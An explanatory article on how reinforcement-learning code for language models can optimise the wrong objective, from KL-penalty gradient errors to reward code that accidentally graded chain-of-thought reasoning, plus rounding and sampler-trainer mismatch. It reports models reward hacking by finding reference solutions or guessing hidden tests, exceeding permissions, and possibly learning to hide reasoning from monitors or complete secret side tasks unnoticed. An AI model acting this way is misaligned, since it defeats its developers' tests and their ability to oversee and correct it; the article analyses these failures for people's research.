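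- For $k_3$, the logarithm again averages to zero. The remaining term gives $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[(\rho/\pi)\,\nabla\log\pi] = -\sum_y \rho(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$. The two models have changed places.
- For $k_2$, the chain rule gives $\log(\pi/\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is exactly the intended gradient.

So the one estimator with a biased value has the correct gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) set out all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and found the faulty pattern in the libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the pseudocode published for GRPO. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mistake to a category error by GRPO's developers, who justified $k_3$ by citing Schulman's post on estimating a value when they needed a gradient.

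The older approach, which Ziegler and colleagues used for GPT-2, subtracts the penalty from the reward. The program then treats the estimate as a plain number and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi$. This gives the correct gradient for $k_1$ but not for the other two.

A small example shows how much the options differ. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model has drifted to 0.9 and 0.1. A single weight, the log-odds of the first answer, sets both probabilities. The table gives the penalty's average gradient with respect to that weight under each option. The correct value is 0.198, and a positive number means the penalty pulls the model back towards the original.

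| Estimator | Differentiated in the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.400 | −0.202 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the model away from the original, much as a flipped sign would, because the neglected answer has a $k_3$ of 2.39 and the favoured one only 0.14. The larger penalty makes the neglected answer rarer still. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, this combination made training collapse partly or completely at every penalty strength tested, on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

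With $k_3$ in the loss, the pull has the right direction but the wrong size. It is too weak for the favoured answer, which makes up nine samples in ten (a factor of 0.44 instead of 0.59), and much too strong for the neglected answer (4 instead of 1.6). Liu, Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in general terms. As the trained model makes an answer far more likely than the original did, the correct factor keeps growing, but the factor from $k_3$ never exceeds 1.

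The swap also changes where training ends up. Tang and Munos show that the optimum is no longer proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, but is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\rho(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the invented GPT-2 example, this lowers the share of cheerful text from 96% to 84% and raises that of explicit text from 0.00015% to about 0.1%, more than 600 times as much. $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ charges heavily for abandoning anything that the original model used to write, and that includes things the developers wanted to get rid of.

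The practical effect depends on how far the model drifts. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics problems with little drift, $k_3$ in the loss did about as well as the correct gradient, probably because the two divergences are nearly equal when the models are similar. They then trained an 8-billion-weight model to imitate a 70-billion-weight model that was very different from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the gradient from $k_3$ did little to reduce it.

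*A Comedy of Estimators* found a difference in ordinary reinforcement learning too. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, with relative gains of 6% on mathematics, the subject of its training, and 19% on college science questions. The Llama model gained more on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). But in an experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the best run had no KL penalty. So a correct penalty is better than an incorrect one, but the scores don't show that a run needs a penalty.

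Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with $k_1$ in the loss and got curves nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that it could also do harm, because the added noise destabilised some runs.

The derivations so far treat a whole answer as one unit, but most programs apply the penalty token by token. Even $k_2$ then gives only part of the gradient, because each token also affects how far the model will drift later in the answer. Tang and Munos found that including these later effects reduced the divergence faster.

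Reusing samples can also cause errors. To save time, programs often make several updates with one set of answers, so the answers come from a slightly older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that each estimate should then be multiplied by the importance weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which corrects for how much more or less likely the answer has become. GRPO's penalty omits this weight.

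The importance weight also fixes the first problem. With fresh samples $w$ equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, so by the product rule the gradient of $w\,k_3$ is $\nabla k_3 + k_3\,\nabla\log\pi$. The second term is the one that automatic differentiation missed. In the two-answer example, it adds −0.202 to 0.400, which gives the correct 0.198.

This correction can also have bugs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes one in TRL's version of GRPO. Under one setting, the code corrected the KL term using the average ratio over the whole answer instead of each token's own ratio. For two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1, so the correction has no effect. No metric revealed the bug. A contributor found it by checking the code against another description of the method.

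Libraries have responded differently. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that select $k_1$ in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and notes that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid called $k_3$+, which reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. This makes it suitable for both measuring the KL and training on it, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

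### Which of these are bugs?

A careful reviewer could approve any of these lines of code. Taking a mean is correct when every context has the same length, and $k_3$ is a good way to measure a divergence that nobody is trying to change. Monitoring the run wouldn't have helped much either. A program with $k_1$ in its loss logs an accurate KL divergence but does nothing to limit it. With the length bias, answers grew longer while rewards rose, which looked like success.

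Tang and Munos call $k_3$ in the loss a "bug rather than a design". Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat the direction of the KL divergence as one of several design choices, and object mainly to the missing importance weight. Both positions are reasonable, because developers often haven't written down which divergence they want. The terminology is also ambiguous. Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, while most of the other papers use it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$. Similarly, "average loss" could mean an average over tokens or over examples.

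Some of the cases are bugs regardless of such choices. Naive accumulation is a bug under either kind of average, because the objective changes with a setting that should only affect memory use. Using $k_1$ in the loss is a bug whichever divergence the developer had in mind, since its average gradient is zero. PPO code that divides by the length of the answer contradicts the formula it is meant to implement. GRPO's own division by length and the use of $k_3$ in the loss are defensible if the developers say that this is what they want to optimise. But if the paper gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$ and the code differentiates $k_3$, the run optimises a different objective from the one in the paper.

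## How has reward code gone wrong in the training of frontier models?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that its reward code had broken its own stated rule about the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Under that rule, the reward should depend on the answer and not on this text. These errors are easier to classify than a disputed average or divergence because the code broke a stated rule.

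The companies want to read a model's reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. But if a grader marks a model down for writing that it means to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it. OpenAI had seen this happen in earlier research and had a policy against grading the reasoning directly. Anthropic (2025) also reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing, that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought.

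### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and an environment is the task together with its surrounding software and scoring code. The faulty environments involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, learned evaluators like the reward model used for GPT-2. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

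A smaller error of the same kind had already occurred in training Opus 4.6. It affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

The problem recurred in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them mentions accidental supervision of the reasoning in "a small fraction of episodes". The company's August risk report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gave figures of 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three Opus models. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. According to a news story on Webull,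 the 2.7% is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%. The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, possibly because it counts only the leaked episodes that Anthropic then trained on.

OpenAI disclosed a similar error in May 2026, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. A new automated system had searched past training runs and found that graders, language models that score other models' work, had read the reasoning in some of them. The released models that OpenAI lists as affected are the Instant versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error did not affect GPT-5.5. It affected 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In an earlier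 post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, so a lack of reported incidents is poor evidence that a developer has had none.

### Why an extra input changes the objective

Let $x$ be the task, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The written objective is the average of $R(x,y)$, and the faulty code computed $R(x,c,y)$ instead. Training affects the reasoning either way, because the model writes both parts and the basic update for one episode is

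$$R \cdot \nabla\big[\log \pi(c|x) + \log \pi(y|x,c)\big]$$

Under the written objective, two episodes that end in the same answer get the same reward, whatever reasoning the model wrote first. Training therefore makes reasoning more likely only if it tends to produce good answers. With the leak, the reward can also depend on the reasoning itself, so training can reinforce reasoning that doesn't tend to produce good answers.

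Suppose a model has to complete a spreadsheet, can't find the figures for March and makes them up. In one episode the model admits this in its reasoning, and in another it doesn't, but the two spreadsheets are identical. A grader that receives only the spreadsheet gives both episodes 8 out of 10. A grader that also receives the reasoning might give 3 to the episode with the admission and 8 to the other. Training on the second grader's scores makes admissions rarer without discouraging the model from making up figures.

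The code no longer computes the stated reward, and the reward curve doesn't show this. Reading the reasoning may even help a grader judge answers more accurately, which would make the faulty environments look better than the correct ones.

### How much harm did it do?

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It compared graders that received the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no easily measurable effect on the scores. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. This is stronger evidence because it compares two runs of the same model.

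Redwood Research accepts most of this. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But both checks could miss a small effect that still matters. Graders given the reasoning agreed with graders not given it about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If changing the prompt alters 3% of the scores, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison can't rule out that including the reasoning alters 1%.

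Redwood gives a hypothetical example that fits all the published evidence, in which the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader lowers the score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the monitorability score wouldn't move. This would involve 1.5% of 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably still show when the model was about to do something harmful. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that it had bad goals.

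Even a tiny error rate can affect many tokens in a frontier training run. Redwood guesses that this run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning altered 1% of the scores in 1.5% of the episodes, about 1.5 billion tokens would have had a wrong reward. That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training spoils the reasoning. OpenAI ran experiments to address this, and all but one put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than for any released model. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare behavior, such as mentioning a bad goal, might change at a different speed.

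Redwood's estimate also assumes that a weak influence on the reward has a proportionally weak effect on training. This is reasonable for the simplest update rule, but it can fail in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and the grader gives seven of them 10 points and the other 9.9 because of something in its reasoning. The mean is 9.9875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the marked-down answer gets an advantage of −2.65. The advantage would be the same if the grader had taken off five points. When a group's answers otherwise tie, a slight preference about the reasoning therefore affects training as much as a strong one.

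Anthropic was less confident than OpenAI that its models were unharmed. In April, it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at hidden reasoning or keeping secrets. One test, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model completes a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the risk report, Anthropic believed that the leak had substantially damaged monitorability, but saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

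The SHADE-Arena result doesn't establish the cause, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which had a smaller leak, did worse on the test than Mythos Preview. That is consistent with the leak being the cause, but it compares only two models. A reader of Redwood's post on Anthropic wondered whether the model controls its reasoning differently in the three affected groups of tasks than in software engineering. Comparing them within a single model would be useful, although habits learned in one kind of task can spread to others.

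### Noninterference

The property that the companies wanted can be written in one line. For any task $x$, answer $y$, and pair of reasonings $c$ and $c'$,

$$R(x,c,y) = R(x,c',y)$$

Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference, which means that changing an input that is supposed to stay private must not change the output. It is much easier to specify than a correct reward, because nobody has to define a good answer. But a reward can satisfy noninterference and still be useless, for example by giving every essay 7 out of 10.

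The property concerns two runs of the reward code, so the score of a single episode can't show whether it holds. Redwood Research describes a direct test, which is to change only the reasoning in random episodes and run the reward code again. If the reward code is an ordinary deterministic program, a single changed score proves a violation, but unchanged scores, however many, don't rule one out, because some other reasoning might have changed the score.

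A language-model grader may give the same episode different scores, so the tester also has to score unaltered episodes repeatedly to measure this variation. Detecting a small effect then takes many samples. Suppose that repeated scores of the same episode have a standard deviation of half a point, and that the reasoning lowers the score by one point in 1% of episodes. The average effect is only 0.01 points, and a tester would need about 40,000 pairs of scores for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Redwood proposes that OpenAI publish a related measure, the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. This would show how much of the reward depends on the reasoning, whereas agreement rates only rule out a large effect.

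Checking what the reward code receives is simpler. If the reasoning never reaches the code, directly or through stored data, the reasoning can't affect the score. A suitable type system could enforce this separation before the program runs. Checking the inputs is stricter than necessary, since a program may receive the reasoning and ignore it, but it avoids the problem of noisy scores.

Redwood thinks a person who read the exact inputs to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the 8% error, provided they knew the inputs weren't supposed to include reasoning. If a share $p$ of episodes is faulty, the chance that 100 random episodes include no faulty ones is $(1-p)^{100}$.

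| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 episodes show no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 0.02% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 82% |
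| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | over 99% |

Redwood guessed that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough for a process that caught most faulty environments before training. Redwood calls these guesses wild speculation. The first guess looks right for a leak of 8%, but if the August figure for Opus 4.6 is correct, a random sample of 100 episodes would probably have missed the leak in that model. Checking a few episodes from every environment would be better, because the fault lies in the environment's code and a random sample can easily miss a rare environment.

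The estimate of a couple of person-weeks also looks too low now that Anthropic has repeatedly found leaks it thought it had removed. Redwood suspects that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. If so, each new environment is another chance to make it, and a one-off audit isn't enough. OpenAI's automated search seems closer to what is needed, although it found these leaks only after the affected models had been released. Even a more laborious process would have been worth it to avoid the current uncertainty about several models' reasoning.

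Reward code that satisfies noninterference doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and Redwood considers it very plausible that this effect matters more than the accidental grading of reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can pass to the newer models. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, thinks that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He points out that Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders are allowed to read it. The noninterference test would not detect this, because that text counts as part of the answer, $y$.

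### Coding errors and badly chosen rewards

The leaks were coding errors, because the code departed from a rule the companies had set. An even clearer example appears in the August report that Mowshowitz quotes. While training the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used conversations in which the assistant had already misbehaved, so that the model would learn to own up. The loss for such data is a weighted sum over tokens,

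$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi(t)$$

and the tokens of the misbehaviour should presumably have had a weight of 0, so that the model learned only from the confession. A bug gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, and the model learned to misbehave as well as to confess. It became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue harmful behaviour that testers had written into its earlier turns. Anthropic fixed the bug, found that the behaviour largely went away, and restarted the training from before the faulty data anyway. This error did produce a visible symptom, helped by the fact that Anthropic had measurements from an earlier model for comparison.

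Whether code counts as a bug can depend on what its developers had decided. Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4, an older model, with its reasoning exposed to graders. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities within the company about whether to avoid such exposure. Without a settled rule, the code violated nothing. A test for noninterference would have revealed the exposure, but nobody had yet decided whether it was a problem.

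Other faults come from the training environments. Before training, Anthropic checks them for mismatches between the prompt and the reward, and for loopholes that allow reward hacking, where a model scores well while violating the spirit of the task. The company found and fixed numerous problems before training Mythos Preview. It knows that the checks missed some, but has not measured how many. When monitoring reveals reward hacking during training, Anthropic recommends finding and fixing the cause, such as an incorrect reward signal or a weakness in the environment's design. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes exceeded their permissions or took destructive shortcuts when staff used them. Anthropic attributes this mainly to a lack of training on such situations, but thinks that badly built environments may have contributed.

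For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In some coding tasks, the model found the reference solution in the project's version history or in files left over from an earlier build. The scoring program may have worked correctly in these cases, since the submitted code passed the tests. The mistake was in the environment, which contained an answer its designers meant to withhold. A complete specification would therefore need to cover the files the model can reach as well as the scoring formula.

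In other episodes, the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would check instead of doing what the task asked. If the test covers only part of the task and the reward is a point for passing it, the written objective rewards partial work. The developers can write a better test or choose a different reward, but proving the scoring code correct wouldn't help, because the code already implements the objective they wrote.

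## Can rounding and nondeterminism change what is optimised?

A training program with correct loss, gradient and reward code can still fail to compute its formulas exactly, because chips round the result of almost every operation. FP32, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, or $2^{24}$, but just above that only the even ones. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the exact answer is halfway between two representable numbers, and the chip rounds it back down to 16,777,216. Adding another 1 gives the same result. But if the program adds the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218.

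Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. The effect is much larger in BF16, a 16-bit format in which 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

### Where the order comes from

Most of a neural network's computation is adding up long lists of products. To do this quickly, a chip might split a list of 1,000 numbers among four cores, have each core add 250 of them, and add the four subtotals. Using eight cores changes the order of the additions, which often changes the last digits of the result.

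*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes language models' varying answers to changes in batch size, which on a server is the number of requests it is processing together. A popular alternative explanation is that cores finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their subtotals in whatever order they arrive. According to the post, however, a forward pass normally adds in a fixed order for a given batch size, and repeating a matrix product on the same data gives exactly the same bits. The order can change with the batch size. When there are few requests, for example, a kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how many other people are using the server.

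The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so later differences can be much larger.

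Batch-invariant kernels solve this problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones, they fix the size of the blocks instead of their number, so a list of 1,000 items always becomes three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, so the unavoidable slowdown is probably smaller.

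For training, what matters is how the rounding errors combine over thousands of updates.

### Noise that averages out

If rounding goes up about as often as down, the errors in the gradient mostly cancel. Training already tolerates the much larger random errors that come from computing each gradient on a sample of the data. Such rounding can still change the trained model, even though the objective stays the same.

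Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small language model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model had previously learned to admit when an attempt had failed, but the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The researchers varied how the program split each batch into mini-batches. They avoided the averaging bug described earlier by using mini-batches of equal size and a loss that doesn't depend on the split, so every split would have given the same gradient in exact arithmetic. Across six configurations, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

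Rounding had much the same effect as a new random seed. Across 20 runs with the same configuration but different seeds, the model admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. The reward didn't determine whether the model should admit failure, so tiny differences early on could grow into large ones.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the model to say "Thanks for the question", but nothing in the prompt determined when. After reinforcement learning, some runs never used the phrase and others used it 90% of the time. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The seed would therefore still have decided whether the model was reliably honest about its failures, even with more precise arithmetic. Penalising drift from the starting model on failed answers narrowed the spread, but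 it also lowered the small model's success at the puzzle.

### Bias that accumulates

Rounding errors are more serious when they are consistently in the same direction. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such case to its source. For more than two years, people training GPT-2 in BF16 with FlashAttention, a fast, memory-saving attention kernel, had reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps.

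In attention, each token gives every earlier token a score. The kernel subtracts the highest score from every score to prevent overflow, then exponentiates the results to get weights. It computes a weighted sum of vectors called values and divides it by the total weight. Before that division, the highest-scoring token has a weight of $e^0$, which is exactly 1, and so does any token tied with it.

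Multiplying a value by exactly 1 leaves its BF16 digits unchanged. Adding two such values of similar size can produce one more digit than BF16 can hold, so the result is either exactly a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two. The small remaining terms in the sum determine which way the halfway cases round. In the part of the network that caused the failure, the values were mostly negative, so the small terms were usually negative too, and the halfway cases rounded to the more negative neighbour.

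In Qiu and Yao's example, the true sum is −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and their midpoint is −4.703125. The small terms put the sum 0.0009 past the midpoint, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. If the two large values had added up to an exact BF16 number, rounding would have discarded the 0.0009, an error of the opposite sign but 17 times smaller. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the output of attention is too negative on average.

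The backward pass multiplies this output by its own gradient and adds up the products to get a number $\delta$ for each token. In the affected features the gradient also tended to be negative, which made $\delta$ too large. For the query weights $W$, which help to determine the scores, the resulting error in the gradient is

$$dW_{\text{exact}} - dW_{\text{BF16}} \approx \alpha\,R\sum_{T}\big(\delta_{\text{BF16}}[T]-\delta_{\text{exact}}[T]\big)$$

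Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $T$ runs over the tokens, and "exact" means the FP32 result. The matrix $R$ was nearly the same for different tokens and training steps. In the steps before the explosion, the sum was consistently positive, so successive updates pushed the weights further in the direction of $R$. The effect was roughly the same as adding a term to the loss that rewarded large weights in that direction. The weights grew abnormally until the loss exploded.

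The researchers found the cause by changing one part of the computation at a time. Using FlashAttention in only the second of the model's 12 layers caused the failure, and replacing FlashAttention in only that layer prevented it. Computing just the weighted sum in FP32 also prevented the failure.

Their repair takes effect when several scores tie for the maximum. If the maximum is positive, the kernel subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice its value. With a maximum of 3, the top weights become $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, instead of 1. The final division cancels this change, so the result is the same in exact arithmetic. However, the products now have more varied digits and no longer round in one direction. With this repair, a small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion under two different optimisers, and a larger one trained for 100,000 steps without one. Qiu and Yao studied only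 GPT-2 models, so other architectures and number formats may fail in other ways.

The faulty and repaired kernels implement the same formula, so a correctness proof that assumes exact arithmetic would hold for both. Distinguishing them would require a formal model of floating-point arithmetic.

### A wrong probability in the update

Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to rounding because its update formula contains the probabilities of the sampled answers. The program that generates the answers, often a fast inference engine such as vLLM, can compute different probabilities from the program that updates the weights. This training–inference mismatch arises because the two programs use different kernels.

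Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the sampling program uses and $\pi$ the one that the training program computes. The intended gradient is on the left, and what the program estimates is on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Multiplying each sampled answer's contribution by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ removes the discrepancy, because $\mu \cdot \pi/\mu = \pi$. This is the same kind of importance weight that corrects for samples from an older model.

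Suppose the trainer omits the importance weight, and a model is halfway through an answer that will be correct whichever of two tokens comes next. Both tokens have an advantage of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives the first one 0.6. As the first token's log-odds rise, its log-probability changes at a rate of 0.5 and the other's at a rate of −0.5. The intended gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5, which is zero because neither token is better. The actual average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, so training makes the first token more likely just because the sampler overproduces it. Importance weights of 0.83 for the first token and 1.25 for the second bring the average back to zero.

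Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this error. At any point in an answer, with $A$ for the expected advantage after each possible next token, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,\nabla\log\pi] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,\nabla\log\pi)$$

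The first term on the right is zero when the two programs compute the same probabilities. When they differ, it pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's where the answer is going well and pushes them away where it is going badly. The executed objective then includes a component that nobody wrote and that depends on how the two programs round.

The sampler and trainer disagree only slightly on most tokens, but small differences add up. If the log-probability of each token differed by an independent random error of about 0.01, the total for an answer of 10,000 tokens would typically differ by about 1, which changes the answer's probability by a factor of nearly three. Disagreement on a single token can also be large. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes runs in which collapse often began with a few tokens, or even one, in an answer. The sampler could give such a token a probability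 above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01.

The mismatch between sampler and trainer is larger in mixture-of-experts models, where only a few subnetworks, called experts, process each token. A small numerical difference can change which experts are used. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on the training framework Miles, describes a case where the sampler uses experts 2 and 7 but the trainer uses 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which wasn't used to produce the token, instead of expert 7. Miles can record which experts the sampler used and make the trainer use the same ones, which takes about 60 MB for a sequence of 32,000 tokens.

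The two programs may not process the same tokens. When a model uses tools over several turns, the software converts the model's output into messages and later converts those messages back into tokens, which sometimes differ from the originals. Miles avoids this by storing the original token IDs.

### How much damage the mismatch does

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separates the effect of mismatched probabilities between the sampling engine and the trainer from other causes of training collapse. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with ordinary vLLM and with VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The vLLM run reached a training reward of 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while the VeXact run rose to 0.753. On separate test problems,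 the final rewards were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

In another experiment, the researchers checked whether each update moved the probabilities of the sampled tokens in the direction their advantages indicated. With vLLM, 17.3% of the changes during the first ten steps were in the wrong direction, compared with none with VeXact.

In one setup, a common monitoring method missed the problem. It estimated how far the model had moved by comparing the trainer's new probabilities with the trainer's earlier ones. For about 700 steps, this estimate was nearly the same as in the stable run, although the reward was already falling. The method did not use the sampler's probabilities, so it could not show that they differed from the trainer's.

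*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem that a better learning-rate schedule can fix. The two accounts are compatible, since errors compound less when updates are smaller. But the VeXact comparison used the same learning rule on both sides, so the mismatch made the stable run unstable.

### Correcting or removing the mismatch

Exact importance weights give the right gradient on average, but rare tokens can have very large weights. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.5, the weight is 500, and that token can dominate the batch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a mixture-of-experts model, its bound on the random error in the gradient was more than 20 times as high with exact weights as with no correction. Developers therefore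 cap the weights or discard extreme samples, which brings back some of the bias.

A single cap affects tokens unevenly, because the same numerical disagreement changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. Yu and colleagues instead use the cap $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 1.9 for one with a probability of 0.1. Training with this cap gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three models they tested.

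Another approach is to change the number format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame the mismatch mainly on BF16. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but the next number after 1 is 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0078 in BF16, so the gaps between numbers just above 1 are eight times smaller in FP16. However, FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500, whereas BF16 goes up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The mismatch between the probabilities that the training and inference programs gave to whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

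The methods were tested on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which the starting model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound training method should be able to reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73–84% | Collapsed |
| Capped weight for each token | BF16 | 82–88% | Collapsed |
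| One weight for the whole answer, extreme answers discarded | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Ordinary importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The ranges cover two training frameworks. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the stable BF16 method scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%. Qi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to what they call the deployment gap. Importance weights make the update follow the gradient for $\pi$, but users receive answers from $\mu$, and the best parameters for $\pi$ may not be the best for $\mu$. Making the two distributions nearly equal can close this gap, but reweighting cannot.

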